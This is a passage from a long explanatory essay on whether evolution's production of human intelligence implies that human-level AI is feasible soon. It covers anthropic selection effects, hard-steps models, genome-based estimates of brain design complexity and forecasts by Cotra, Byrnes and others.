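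Evolution also had a realistic world already available for testing its designs. An engineer repeating the process would have to simulate one, and Cotra's 10⁴¹ operations cover only the nervous systems. This omission is the figure's most serious weakness as an upper bound. Ahuja and Schmidt set out to work on this criticism, which the forecaster Nuño Sempere had raised, but made little progress. A simulation accurate to the level of particles would require far too much computation to be feasible. An engineer could test robots in the real world instead, but only in real time, and Shulman and Bostrom estimate that important stages of evolution might then take millions of years.

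Shulman and Bostrom doubt that such realism is necessary. They think an artificial environment that rewards abstract reasoning would probably produce it faster than a copy of the ancient savannah. Progress up to 2026 partly supports them, since AI has advanced much faster in mathematics and programming, where a computer can set and mark the tasks, than at household chores, which are difficult to simulate. The difficulty of simulating a realistic environment is therefore a better reason to doubt forecasts of machines that do every kind of work than forecasts of machines that only have to think.

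Engineers have one more advantage, which the calculations leave out. They can train a network on what people have already written instead of starting with worms. Commenters on Cotra's 2022 update disagreed about how much this helps. One argued that a newborn's brain resembles a network that evolution has already trained, so a fair comparison has to include the enormous amount of computation evolution used. Another replied that people learn nearly everything after birth, partly because the genome is too small to hold much knowledge. Cotra's estimates of the computation needed differ by 13 orders of magnitude depending on whether they count one lifetime or all of evolution.

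Turning "not extremely difficult" into a date requires an estimate of how much faster engineers are than evolution. If evolution took a billion years and engineers are a million times faster, they will typically need about 1,000 years. In Davidson's model, this corresponds to a first-trial probability of about 1 in 1,000, or a 2.2 per cent chance by 2050. A forecast of 0.1 per cent by 2050 implies a typical wait of about 24,000 years, so engineers would be only about 40,000 times faster than evolution. If only a hundredth of those billion years of selection affected intelligence, they would be only about 400 times faster.

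Nobody has measured this ratio, and a sceptic can reasonably object that years are a poor unit of comparison. Evolution tested a huge number of animals at once, while a laboratory can afford only a few large training runs. The starting figure of a billion years may also be far too low, because it is the time evolution took on a planet where it did produce human-level intelligence.

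## Whether evolution's success on Earth could have been luck

Evolution may have produced human-level intelligence on Earth by extraordinary luck, and human existence alone cannot rule this out. Shulman and Bostrom contrast two possibilities. In one, algorithms for intelligence are plentiful, small improvements lead steadily from the first nervous systems to human brains, and human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life. In the other, workable algorithms are so rare that evolution finds one on only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. In both cases, every species able to consider the question will find that evolution produced it.

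This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can gather evidence only where they exist. Sandberg's *Observer selection effects* illustrates selection bias more broadly with an example from the Second World War. Military analysts counted the bullet holes in returning aircraft to decide where to add armour. The statistician Abraham Wald advised them to put it where they saw no holes, because aircraft hit in those places had not come back. Anyone who studies evolution on Earth is in a similar position, since nobody can examine the planets where intelligence never appeared.

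The objection removes the most obvious reason to think that intelligence wasn't hard to evolve, which is also the main support for a premise that both evolutionary arguments share. But it doesn't show that intelligence was hard to evolve.

A forum post, *Computation complexity of AGI design*, uses the objection to defend a sceptical view. Its author conjectures that the work needed to design a general intelligence grows exponentially with the length of the program. The existence of brains is a problem for this conjecture, as it is for the Ingenia theorem. The author answers that evolution's chance of success was "insanely low", but that in an infinite universe it still succeeds somewhere, and people can ask how it succeeded only in the places where it did. If so, engineers are unlikely to design human-level AI from scratch in the near future and would have to copy the human brain instead.

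### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about what people may conclude from the fact that they exist. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two leading rules with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10; if tails, a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Nobody can see into another room. Someone who knows all this discovers that their room number is ten or lower, and wonders how the coin landed.

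Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly selected from their reference class, all the observers they count as comparable to themselves. Before learning the room number, the person gives heads a 50 per cent chance. A low number is certain after heads but has only a 1 per cent chance after tails, so finding one favours heads by 100 to one.

The Self-Indication Assumption adds that people should treat their own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails creates 100 times as many people as heads, so the person first considers tails 100 times as likely. Learning that their room number is low then makes heads and tails equally likely.

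| | Chance of heads before learning the room number | Chance of heads after learning it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Sampling | 50% | 99% |
| Self-Indication | 1% | 50% |

The rules also disagree about evolution. Under Self-Sampling, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, everyone in the class lives on a planet where evolution succeeded, however rare such planets are, so our existence is no evidence either way. Under Self-Indication, someone who began with equal confidence in easy and hard evolution should consider easy evolution 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely, because it would produce 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if biologists found evidence favouring hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one, a believer in Self-Indication should happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that evolution was not hard.

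Self-Indication does not favour the easiest possible evolution, however. Intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear on Earth, and astronomers see no sign of it anywhere else. If it appeared quickly on nearly every planet, few civilisations would arise so late and see no others. The rule therefore allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but nowhere near as rare as once in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets.

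Many people distrust Self-Indication because it can settle a biological question with so little biological evidence. In a well-known objection, the Presumptuous Philosopher, physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between two theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher who accepts Self-Indication tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is almost certainly true. Self-Indication also makes it certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, if one initially gave this any positive probability.

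But Self-Sampling is awkward too, because its answers depend on the choice of reference class. If the class in the coin example includes only people who have discovered that they are in the first ten rooms, the discovery no longer favours heads. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, argues that Self-Indication is the better rule and that people should consider accepting the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion. *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropics* rejects this style of reasoning altogether as probabilistically incoherent. Because the dispute is unsettled, a forecaster has to consider both rules. Under Self-Indication, the chance that intelligence was hard to evolve is negligible almost regardless of the fossil evidence, while under Self-Sampling the answer depends on other evidence.

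### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Because of selection effects, observers are guaranteed to find that every step leading to them happened. They are not guaranteed to find that any step happened twice, or that similar abilities evolved in other branches of the tree of life. If a trait evolved independently in several lineages, that is therefore much better evidence that it evolves easily than if it appeared only in the observers' own lineage.

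Complex behaviour has evolved separately in several lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses still evolved more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles have, along with memory, visual communication and the use of tools. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves. One captive crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook without training and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which separated from our line about 100 million years ago, use tools, have a sense of number and can recognise themselves in a mirror.

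These cases make it hard to believe that evolution needed astronomical luck to get from a worm's nervous system to a crow's brain. Shulman and Bostrom point out several places where luck could still hide:

- Nervous systems themselves may have evolved only once, and computer models of neurons may leave out something subtle that was very hard to find.
- The shared ancestor may have had an obscure feature that made later intelligence possible. Eyes evolved many times, for example, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor of animals with eyes already had.
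- An octopus or a crow may think in a way that evolution could never have extended to human level, just as a chess program can't grow into a general intelligence.
- No other lineage has reached human level, so the distance from a crow or an elephant to a person may have required luck of its own.

No other species has reached human level, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that the last stage is hard. Humans have driven many species extinct and are firmly established as the dominant tool-users. If the first species to reach human level usually prevents a second from doing so, most civilisations will be alone on their planet even if the last stage is easy.

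### Carter's argument and hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter compared the time evolution took to produce people, about 4 billion years, with how long Earth can support life, about 5.5 billion years by recent estimates. He saw no reason for the two to be similar, since the first depends on biology and the second on the Sun.

Carter then asked how long evolution would need on average to produce intelligence on a planet like Earth if nothing cut it short. The answer could be anything from a few million years to many trillions, so it would be a coincidence if it were close to the planet's lifetime. If the average were much shorter, intelligence should have appeared when Earth was young. If it were much longer, intelligence would never evolve on most planets, and where it did, it would usually appear late. Since people appeared late, Carter concluded that the average is probably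 much longer and that intelligent life is rare.

To explain why intelligence might take so long, he proposed that it required one or more hard steps, which are evolutionary changes whose expected waiting time is longer than a planet can support life. The origin of life and the first complex cells are common candidates.

The economist Robin Hanson used an example with locks to show why the fossil record is such weak evidence of how hard each step was. Someone has one hour to open five locks in order, by trial and error. On average the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Nearly everyone fails, but we hear only about the people who succeed. They open the two easy locks in about the usual time and spend about 0.2 or 0.3 hours on each of the other three. Even if one lock took a million years on average, people who opened all five within the hour would have spent about as long on it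 as on the other hard locks. The time left over at the end also tends to be about that long.

The remaining time therefore gives a clue to the number of hard steps. If a step has a tiny, constant chance of happening each year, doubling the time available doubles the chance that it happens. With two steps in sequence, doubling the time multiplies the chance of completing both by four. In general, for n hard steps:

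chance of finishing by time t ∝ tⁿ

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) notes that cancer follows a similar law. A human cancer typically needs six or seven unlikely mutations, and researchers sometimes infer the number from how its frequency rises over time.

If intelligence requires n hard steps, then among planets where it appears within the available time T, the share where it has appeared by time t is (t/T)ⁿ. Earth has used about 4.4 of its 5.5 billion years, or 80 per cent. With seven hard steps, only 0.8⁷, or 21 per cent, of those planets would have produced intelligence as early as Earth did, which matches Hanson's figure.

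| Hard steps | Successful planets at least as early as Earth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 12 | 7% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | 2 in 10 billion |

Earth's history is quite compatible with seven steps but not with a hundred. Carter first proposed only one or two, because he thought Earth would remain habitable for about another 5 billion years. He raised his figure to five or six in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), after estimates of the remaining time fell to about a billion years.

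A reply in an online discussion of Shulman and Bostrom's paper explained why this limit on the number of hard steps helps the case for AI. Without it, someone might have expected hundreds of hard innovations in brain design alone, or even a billion. If there were only a handful in the whole history of life, engineers have far fewer lucky innovations to reproduce. But the limit doesn't restrict how hard each step is, and a single step could still be so hard that evolution completes it on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

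### The last six million years

The prospects for AI depend more on which steps in evolution were hard than on how many were. If the luck came at the origin of life or of the complex cell, intelligence would be rare in the universe but not hard to build, because engineers can skip those stages. Luck in the design of brains would be an obstacle to building AI.

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split only about 6 million years ago. Hard steps tend to be spread evenly through a planet's history, so two are unlikely to occur in such a short time. If there were seven and the last came with human intelligence, the other six could each have occurred at any point in the preceding 4.4 billion years. The chance that at least one fell in the final 6 million would be about 0.8 per cent. Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that at most one hard step has occurred since the split.

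The change from ape to human could have included a hard step even though it was quick, because the last hard step can come just before intelligence appears. Only easy steps then remain, so observers soon arrive. Some people mistakenly claim that the change was too quick to include any hard step. *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, a forum question about Cotra's estimates, makes this claim.

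*Computation complexity of AGI design* describes how evolution might have reached human intelligence by luck. Its author divides that intelligence into an easy part, which natural selection can improve gradually, and a hard part, which it can find only by luck. In this account, a chimp-like ancestor acquired the hard part, and selection then quickly improved the easy part. The author is unsure when the hard step occurred. A commenter replied that chimpanzees already show self-awareness, problem-solving and some understanding of other minds, which would place the hard step earlier.

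Language is a natural candidate for a late hard step, since no other animal has anything quite like it. Yet language models now write fluently and prove theorems, which no chimpanzee can do. If evolution needed extraordinary luck to produce the abilities behind this, engineers have got around much of the problem by using billions of examples of human writing. A sceptic can still argue that the hard step was an ability AI lacks, such as learning a job from a few examples, but this needs evidence about that ability, because the timing of human evolution doesn't show which ability was hard to evolve.

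Another objection is that the basic hard-steps model ignores disasters, such as the asteroid that helped to wipe out the dinosaurs. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, added catastrophes that undo earlier steps. After a vulnerable step, the next one has to happen before a catastrophe destroys the progress, so observers may look back on several hard steps close together. If complex life is more fragile than simple life, the steps also come faster towards the present. Evolutionary dead ends have a similar effect, because a hard step has to happen before some easier change closes off the route.

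This weakens the case for at most one hard step since the human line split from the chimpanzees, but only if something threatened the human line often enough. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall tested constant rates of up to 100 catastrophes in a planet's habitable lifetime, or about one every 55 million years on Earth. For several hard steps to fit into 6 million years, threats would have to come much more often. A small population of large-brained apes might have faced extinction that often, so several hard steps remain possible.

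### Rare intelligence, or no hard steps at all

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues turned Carter's argument into a full calculation. They considered up to four transitions: the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. They assumed almost no knowledge of how long each should take, so they spread the probability evenly over every power of ten from the time a bacterium needs to divide up to 10¹⁹ years. They then used the fossil dates to update these estimates, accounting for the fact that observers can exist only where all the transitions finished in time.

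The dates are strong evidence against very fast transitions, but they can't be used to tell slow ones from extremely slow ones. A model with the origin of life, complex cells and intelligence initially assigned 27 per cent probability to rates that would give a planet like Earth more than a 1 per cent chance of intelligent life. After it was updated on the dates, it assigned those rates only 0.2 per cent, and assigned more than 90 per cent to rates that would give such a planet less than one chance in a trillion.

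Much of this pessimism comes from the starting assumptions. The fossil record provides no evidence against a waiting time of 10¹⁸ years, so such times keep most of the probability the forecaster gave them at the start. To put even a tenth of the final probability on rates that give a planet better than a one-in-ten chance of producing intelligent life, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues would have had to assume that no transition takes longer than 40 billion years on average, which they consider unreasonably restrictive. They also accept that Self-Indication would reverse their result. The model includes the origin of life and complex cells, so intelligent life could be as rare as they think even if brains evolve easily once animals exist.

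Carter ruled out a short average waiting time partly because he found it hard to think of anything that could have delayed the evolution of humans for so long. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) reply in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that geologists can easily suggest a cause, such as a lack of oxygen. The air contained almost no oxygen for roughly the first half of Earth's history. It did not reliably contain enough for permanent human settlement until about 400 million years ago, when 91 per cent of Earth's history had passed. Fire needs even more oxygen than people do. On this view, each major change came reasonably soon after the environment allowed it, and there may have been no hard steps.

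Mills and colleagues also question whether the supposed hard steps happened only once. One example is an amoeba, *Paulinella*, whose ancestors took in photosynthetic bacteria about 100 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants had done the same. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with about half a million species of land plants. If such a small group had died out a billion years ago, nobody would know it had happened twice. In other cases, the first lineage to make a change may have taken over the resources and stopped others from following. Even human-like intelligence may have evolved more than once among our extinct relatives.

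In the model that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use, a second independent origin would rule out extremely long waiting times. Oxygen alone does not rule them out. When the researchers assumed that the last two transitions could not begin until the environment was ready, fast rates became more likely, but rates that give less than one chance in a trillion still had over 60 per cent of the probability.

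Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model, and their explanation requires the rise of oxygen to have been likely. Otherwise, evolution's success would still have depended on luck, but in geology rather than biology. But they offer the kind of delay that Carter could not think of, which makes Earth's timing much weaker evidence that intelligence is rare.

### What luck does to computing estimates

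Selection effects could also undermine Cotra's use of evolution's 10⁴¹ operations as an upper bound on the computation AI needs. If evolution succeeds on only one planet in 10²⁰, an engineer who repeated that computation once would almost certainly fail.

A reply to the forum question explains why multiplying Cotra's figure by 10²⁰, which would give 10⁶¹ operations, is usually far too large an adjustment. Separate planets can't build on each other's progress, so one long search is much more effective than many short ones. With n hard steps, the chance of success grows as tⁿ, where t is the length of the search, so making success 10²⁰ times more likely requires only 10^(20/n) times as much searching. For ten hard steps, that is 100 times as much, which would raise Cotra's figure to 10⁴³. For two steps it is 10¹⁰ times as much, and for one it is 10²⁰ times.

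For a given rarity of intelligence, more hard steps therefore make the correction smaller. The figure of one planet in 10²⁰ is a rough guess based on how far apart civilisations might be. If the universe is infinite, the true figure could be far smaller, and under Self-Sampling the correction has no firm limit. However, hard steps that came before the first neurons should not count, because engineers never have to repeat them.

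### How far the objection lowers the prior

Suppose a forecaster would give human-level AI a 20 per cent chance by 2050 if it was not hard for human brains to evolve from the first nervous systems, but only a 0.1 per cent chance if it was. Before considering that people exist, the forecaster is 70 per cent sure that it was hard. The overall forecast is then about 6 per cent, close to what Davidson's best guess gives from base rates alone.

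| What the forecaster takes into account | Chance that brains were hard to evolve | Forecast for 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about evolution | 70% | 6% |
| People exist, ignoring selection effects | Almost 0% | 20% |
| People exist, under Self-Indication | Almost 0% | 20% |
| People exist, under Self-Sampling | 70% | 6% |
| The same, plus evidence from other animals and timing | 44% | 11% |

The last row is based on the assumption that the evidence from octopuses, crows and elephants, together with the limit on recent hard steps, is three times as probable if brains were not hard to evolve as it is if they were. Nobody has measured this ratio, and readers who doubt that intelligence like a crow's could ever evolve to a human level would have reason to use a smaller ratio.

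Under Self-Indication, the objection therefore barely weakens the evolutionary argument. Under Self-Sampling, it cancels the increase from 6 to 20 per cent, and the other evidence then restores part of it. But the objection does not push the forecast below 6 per cent, its level before evolution was considered. To bring it below 1 per cent, the forecaster would have to be more than 95 per cent sure that brains were hard to evolve. Someone who began 70 per cent sure would need evidence favouring that view by about nine to one. Selection effects can't provide it, because they only remove evidence for the opposite view.

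## What the genome and the brain suggest about a simple algorithm

The human genome, the full set of genetic instructions a person inherits, would roughly fill one compact disc. Since a brain grows from those instructions, some writers infer that the method behind human thought must be short enough for people to discover. If they are right, human-level AI may be much easier to design than the brain's complexity suggests.

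Their claim concerns a learning algorithm, the rules by which a system changes in response to experience. Those rules can be far shorter than a description of what the system learns. Andrej Karpathy has published about 600 lines of code that, with standard software libraries, train a copy of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Even the smallest GPT-2 has 124 million adjustable numbers, all set by training. An adult brain is likewise the product of an inherited design and decades of learning, so its complexity is a poor guide to how complicated the design is.

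### Nielsen's calculation

The physicist Michael Nielsen put numbers on this in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. He starts with the genetic differences between humans and chimpanzees, because he guesses that they contain the most interesting principles of human thought. The two genomes differ at about 125 million of their roughly 3 billion base pairs, the chemical units of DNA. There are four kinds of base pair, so recording one takes two bits:

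125 million base pairs × 2 bits = 250 million bits

Nobody knows how much of this difference affects the brain. Nielsen assumes half, or 125 million bits. Much of English text is predictable, so each letter carries only about one bit. At that rate, 125 million bits is equivalent to 125 million letters, or 25 million words, which is about 30 times the length of the King James Bible. No single person could master it, but Nielsen thinks a group of specialists might.

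A full description of the brain's wiring, with ten numbers for each of 100 trillion connections, would be roughly half a billion times as long, at about 70 quadrillion bits (7 × 10¹⁶). The genome therefore can't list the connections. It can contain only general rules for building a brain, and growth and experience must determine the details.

Nielsen's figure of 250 million bits leaves out where each difference lies in the genome. Including the locations could raise the total to about a billion bits, but many of the differences probably have no effect. A bigger problem is that his figure describes the changes needed to turn one kind of brain into another, and engineers do not have a chimpanzee brain to start from. The whole genome gives a safer upper limit of about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, which is still about 12 million times less than the information in the brain's wiring.

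Even a short design may be very hard to find. A 128-bit encryption key takes up only as much space as 16 letters, yet no computer could find it by trying every possibility. A nearly correct key is useless, so the searcher can't tell when a guess is close. An imperfect brain design is probably still useful, because evolution improved brains gradually and each version had to work. But if any stage required a large, improbable change, the size of the genome would not reveal it.

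Nielsen doesn't believe that anyone will ever find a program of up to a thousand lines that implements human-level intelligence. He still recommends acting as though one exists, because optimists try new things and so discover more. A forecaster can accept this advice about research without raising the probability of human-level AI. Nielsen also recalls that the mathematician Jack Schwartz said in a 1980s debate on AI that some of the developments under discussion might be "one hundred Nobel prizes away". Even if each of those discoveries were a simple idea, finding a hundred of them could take longer than finding one complicated idea.

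### Is the genome a description of the brain?

In 2010 the inventor Ray Kurzweil similarly estimated that the genome would compress to about 50 million bytes, and that half of this, or about a million lines of code, concerned the brain. The biologist PZ Myers replied that Kurzweil did not understand the brain. He argued that genes provide cells with proteins, not a blueprint. The proteins interact with each other, and the cells then divide, move and exchange signals as the embryo grows. Anyone working out a brain from a DNA sequence would have to understand all these interactions.

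Myers was right that nobody will learn how people think by reading DNA. Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to, and had used the genome only to set an upper limit on how much design information the brain could contain. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, gave much the same reply to a reader who mentioned the machinery of the cell and the womb. He argued that the limit still holds because the genome specifies that machinery too.

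This answers most of the objection, but cells also rely on chemistry that the genome doesn't have to encode. A short gene can produce a complicated protein because the protein folds itself, while a computer program would have to calculate any comparable process. If thinking depends on such details, a program that reproduced it might be much longer than the genome. The genome argument therefore assumes that engineers can separate the rules of learning from the cells that carry them out.

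Researchers have made that assumption since 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described each neuron as a logic device that is either on or off. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) emphasises how much variety among brain cells this description leaves out. Some of that variety is surely irrelevant to intelligence. Byrnes gives the example of the circuit that determines which muscles contract during vomiting, which no AI developer needs to understand. But until somebody knows how the brain learns, it is hard to tell which other parts developers can ignore.

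### Rewired ferrets and the uniform cortex

An experiment published in 2000 suggests that a brain region can be suited to more than its usual job, which would be unlikely if the brain used a separate method for every ability. A team led by the neuroscientist Mriganka Sur rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the auditory cortex, the part of the brain's outer layer that normally processes sound.

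As Nielsen recounts, the auditory cortex then developed features of the visual cortex. Groups of neurons came to respond to particular orientations and formed an untidy map that clearly resembled the usual one. In simple tests with flashing lights, the ferrets seemed able to see with this region. The experiment is good evidence that the two regions share some principles of learning. It is much weaker evidence that the same principles explain planning or language, because both regions process the senses and the tests covered only crude vision.

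The cortex also looks similar throughout. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that all of it performs the same basic operation. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes about 100 million repeating units, each with around six layers of cells. Byrnes considers the cortex a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings, and thinks it is the main source of human intelligence.

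"More or less" could cover large differences between parts of the cortex. Anatomists divide each half of the human cortex into about 50 areas with visibly different arrangements of cells. Byrnes acknowledges that dozens of theories about the layers contradict each other, and that the simulations based on them are toys with no practical use. Without a theory that works, nobody can say whether the differences between areas are minor adjustments or essential to the design.

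### Many mechanisms and inborn abilities

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, expected to find no common method. In his "Society of Mind" theory from the 1970s and 1980s, intelligence comes from many simple processes that are very different from one another. "The trick is that there is no trick," he wrote. He pointed out that the brain has hundreds of regions with different structures, many of them involved in different mental activities.

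Some behaviours, including music, dance, swearing and the use of verbs, also appear in every known culture, which suggests that people inherit more than a general ability to learn. Nielsen replies that common principles could lie behind all these differences, just as gravity explains the movements of planets, comets and stars. But a simple explanation does not always tell an engineer how to build something. For example, natural selection explains why animals have kidneys but would be little help to someone designing one.

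The neuroscientist Anthony Zador has used the size of the genome to support a similar view. A foal can walk within hours of birth and a young spider can hunt without lessons, so their genomes must contain rules that produce brains already wired for these tasks. The genome has a small capacity compared with the wiring it has to produce, which Zador calls the "genomic bottleneck". He argues that evolution did most of an animal's learning over hundreds of millions of years and passed on the results in compressed form, and that the animal adds comparatively little by learning during its own life.

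The genome's size limits how much an animal can inherit, but 750 megabytes is enough for thousands of specialised rules. If Zador is right, someone who discovered how the cortex learns would still not know the initial wiring that lets it learn so efficiently.

Evolution may also have provided teaching signals. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* proposes that the brain has many specific cost functions, which are measures of error that a learning system tries to reduce. Different cost functions might teach different parts of the cortex what an animal must know to survive. The cortex could then follow one simple rule, and the complexity would be in the cost functions that train it.

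Byrnes accepts much of this. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, which he revised in January 2026, he divides the brain into a learning part, mainly the cortex, and a steering part that supplies inborn drives. Of these drives, he says an AGI would need curiosity and probably a tendency to pay attention to human speech and activity, perhaps only early in training. He leaves out hunger, fear of spiders and the social instincts, partly because people whose social instincts differ greatly can all be highly intelligent. But those people share nearly all their other inherited equipment, so comparing them can't show how much of it an AGI could do without.

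Some evidence fits both views. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no shared language created a sign language with its own grammar. Byrnes cites this to show how differently children and language models learn, since a model trained on no grammatical language would not invent one. A supporter of inborn grammar could cite it as evidence that children start with a great deal already in place.

### Chimpanzees, rats and larger brains

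The human and chimpanzee lines split only 5 or 6 million years ago, which left evolution little time to redesign the brain, although one hard step could still have occurred. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel estimated that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly the number expected in a primate brain of its size, so by that measure it is an enlarged primate brain.

Scott Alexander has suggested that the hard part was evolving a brain as good as a rat's, and that the rest was mostly making it bigger. Nervous systems are well over 500 million years old, and rats and people had a common ancestor less than 100 million years ago, so most of that time came before the ancestor. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* explains that evolution might still have needed many genetic changes afterwards, because a larger brain needs more blood vessels and better protection against cancer,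 whereas a researcher can scale up a program by changing one number and buying more chips.

Cortex size can't fully explain human intelligence. In 2014, Heidi Mortensen and colleagues counted about 37 billion neurons in the neocortex (which is nearly all of the cortex in mammals) of the long-finned pilot whale, almost twice as many as people have. Whales have no hands and cannot make fire, so they might be unable to use human-like intelligence even if they had it. Still, anyone who thinks a large enough cortex automatically produces human-level intelligence has to explain why whales show no clear sign of it.

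Grace (2015) argues in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* that the similarity of two brains does not imply that engineering AI to go from one's level to the other's will be easy. She was answering people who expected AI to pass rapidly from the level of the slowest humans to that of the cleverest because human brains are nearly identical. She compares human brains to a yard full of rocket cars, some of which barely move because their fuel tanks are broken. Repairing one might take an afternoon, since almost all the design work is already done. Someone whose first home-made car has just reached two miles an hour may need two centuries of engineering to match the repaired car.

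The comparison between chimpanzees and humans has a similar weakness. A small genetic change was enough to produce a human brain because the rest of the design already existed. The small size of that change would help engineers only after they had built the equivalent of a chimpanzee's brain, or of a rat's if Alexander is right.

AI can prove theorems, but a rat is much better than most robots at finding its way through an unfamiliar, cluttered house. Moravec thought that abstract reasoning was a recent addition to the brain and worked only because it relied on much older skills of perception and movement. Language models have acquired a good deal of abstract reasoning without those skills, which is evidence against it. But they learned to reason from text written by people who had those skills, so they are not a clear test of his view.

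### How much of the difference is culture?

People also know far more than chimpanzees because they learn from earlier generations. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that this accumulated culture, more than individual cleverness, explains human success. He cites a 2007 study by Esther Herrmann and colleagues, in which children aged two and a half did about as well as chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantity and cause, but were much better at learning from others.

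In debates about AI, the economist Robin Hanson has made the related argument that the decisive change was an ability to share and build on innovations. A forum post, *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, explains how this could cause a sudden leap without a sudden improvement in brains. Individual animals had long been able to learn much faster than their genes could change, but little of what they learned passed to the next generation. Once culture made it possible to pass on much more, knowledge built up far faster than evolution had ever added it.

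If this is right, the 125 million bits in Nielsen's calculation need not contain a special mechanism for thought. Most of the important ones might just make people better at imitating and talking to each other. That would support the view that the basic design of the brain is old and needed only modest changes.

Even if the brain uses a simple learning algorithm, a machine with the same algorithm but no access to culture might achieve very little. People with essentially modern brains lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed, and no individual brain invented computers or rockets from nothing. Engineers can give a machine access to human culture, though, because much of it exists as text.

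### Byrnes's core algorithm

Byrnes doubts that training on text will be enough to produce AGI, by which he means a system that could, for example, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. He thinks language models will never do this and expects researchers to find a different method, which he calls a "simple(ish) core of intelligence".

Byrnes's main evidence is that one brain design coped with life on the African savannah and later produced farming, science and spacecraft. Our ancestors did nothing like rocket engineering, so evolution can't have given people special rules for it. The learning method has to rely on very general facts, such as that patterns recur and that large things consist of smaller ones. Byrnes finds it hard to see how a method based on such general assumptions could be impossibly intricate. The argument is persuasive about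 the parts of the brain that learn engineering, but it doesn't rule out that they use a large number of general tricks.

He also expects the method to need very little computing power. He guesses one gaming graphics chip could train and run a human-level system. Training would take a thousandth of the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations OpenAI used for GPT-4. His forecast for superintelligence of this kind is "probably 5 to 25 years", though he says nobody really knows. Counted from June 2025, that means 2030 to 2050. He gave the same range in January 2026.

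Byrnes answers the obvious objection that somebody would already have found such a powerful method by arguing that simple ideas can go unnoticed for a long time, as wheels on suitcases did. He also pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, then still unsolved despite a million-dollar prize, and said its proof might turn out to be short and elegant. In November 2026, as Williams reported, Alpöge proved it with Claude's help, and independent mathematicians confirmed the proof. This supports Byrnes's point that a problem can go unsolved for generations and then be solved. But the original proof was extremely long, and a language model helped to find it, although Byrnes expects such systems to remain only research tools.

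Past failure may also be weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers could not afford to test learning methods at the scale of a human brain. A commenter estimated in 2025 that a brain performs roughly 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and that a training run of that size cost about $200,000 and would cost $30,000 five years later. Cotra's median for her lifetime anchor was more than 10,000 times larger than the commenter's figure, so the estimate is very uncertain. If it is roughly right, many laboratories can now try ideas that nobody could have tested properly in 2010. The commenter gave AGI about a 20 per cent chance within a decade even if progress with current methods stalled.

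Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, disputed the inference that a simple core would lead to rapid success. He wrote that language models also have a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, but they still took many years to develop. He also thinks the brain looks far more complicated than a language model. Another critic suggested that the brain might combine about 20 separate innovations, each useful alone and hard to discover. The genome is certainly large enough to encode 20. If researchers needed five years for each and could work on only one at a time, they would need a century.

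A third critic thought current networks might already use much the same method as the cortex. Several different network designs perform about as well as the transformer, the design behind most language models. This suggests they share a limit that a cleverer design won't remove. If so, researchers may already have the simple core and need only more computing power, better data or additional parts.

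These critics mostly dispute how suddenly AI will improve, and their objections do not lead to a near-zero forecast. A more sceptical reader wrote that neuroscience is an old field that has not found a core algorithm and might never find one, because none may exist. If language models stalled, this reader saw no compelling reason to expect a much better method within 5 or 10 years.

Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) offers a rough way to estimate the wait. It uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted T years will probably last about as long again. In its usual form, the chance that it ends within the next t years is:

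t / (T + t)

Here the thing that lasts is the gap since the last comparable breakthrough. Alexander counts nine years since the transformer, so the rule gives an even chance of another advance that important within nine years, and a 25 per cent chance within three. The same formula gives these chances for the 24 years to 2050:

| Size of advance needed | Years since the last one | Chance of another by 2050 |
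|---|---|---|
| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 73% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 60% |
| The multi-layer network (1967) | 59 | 29% |

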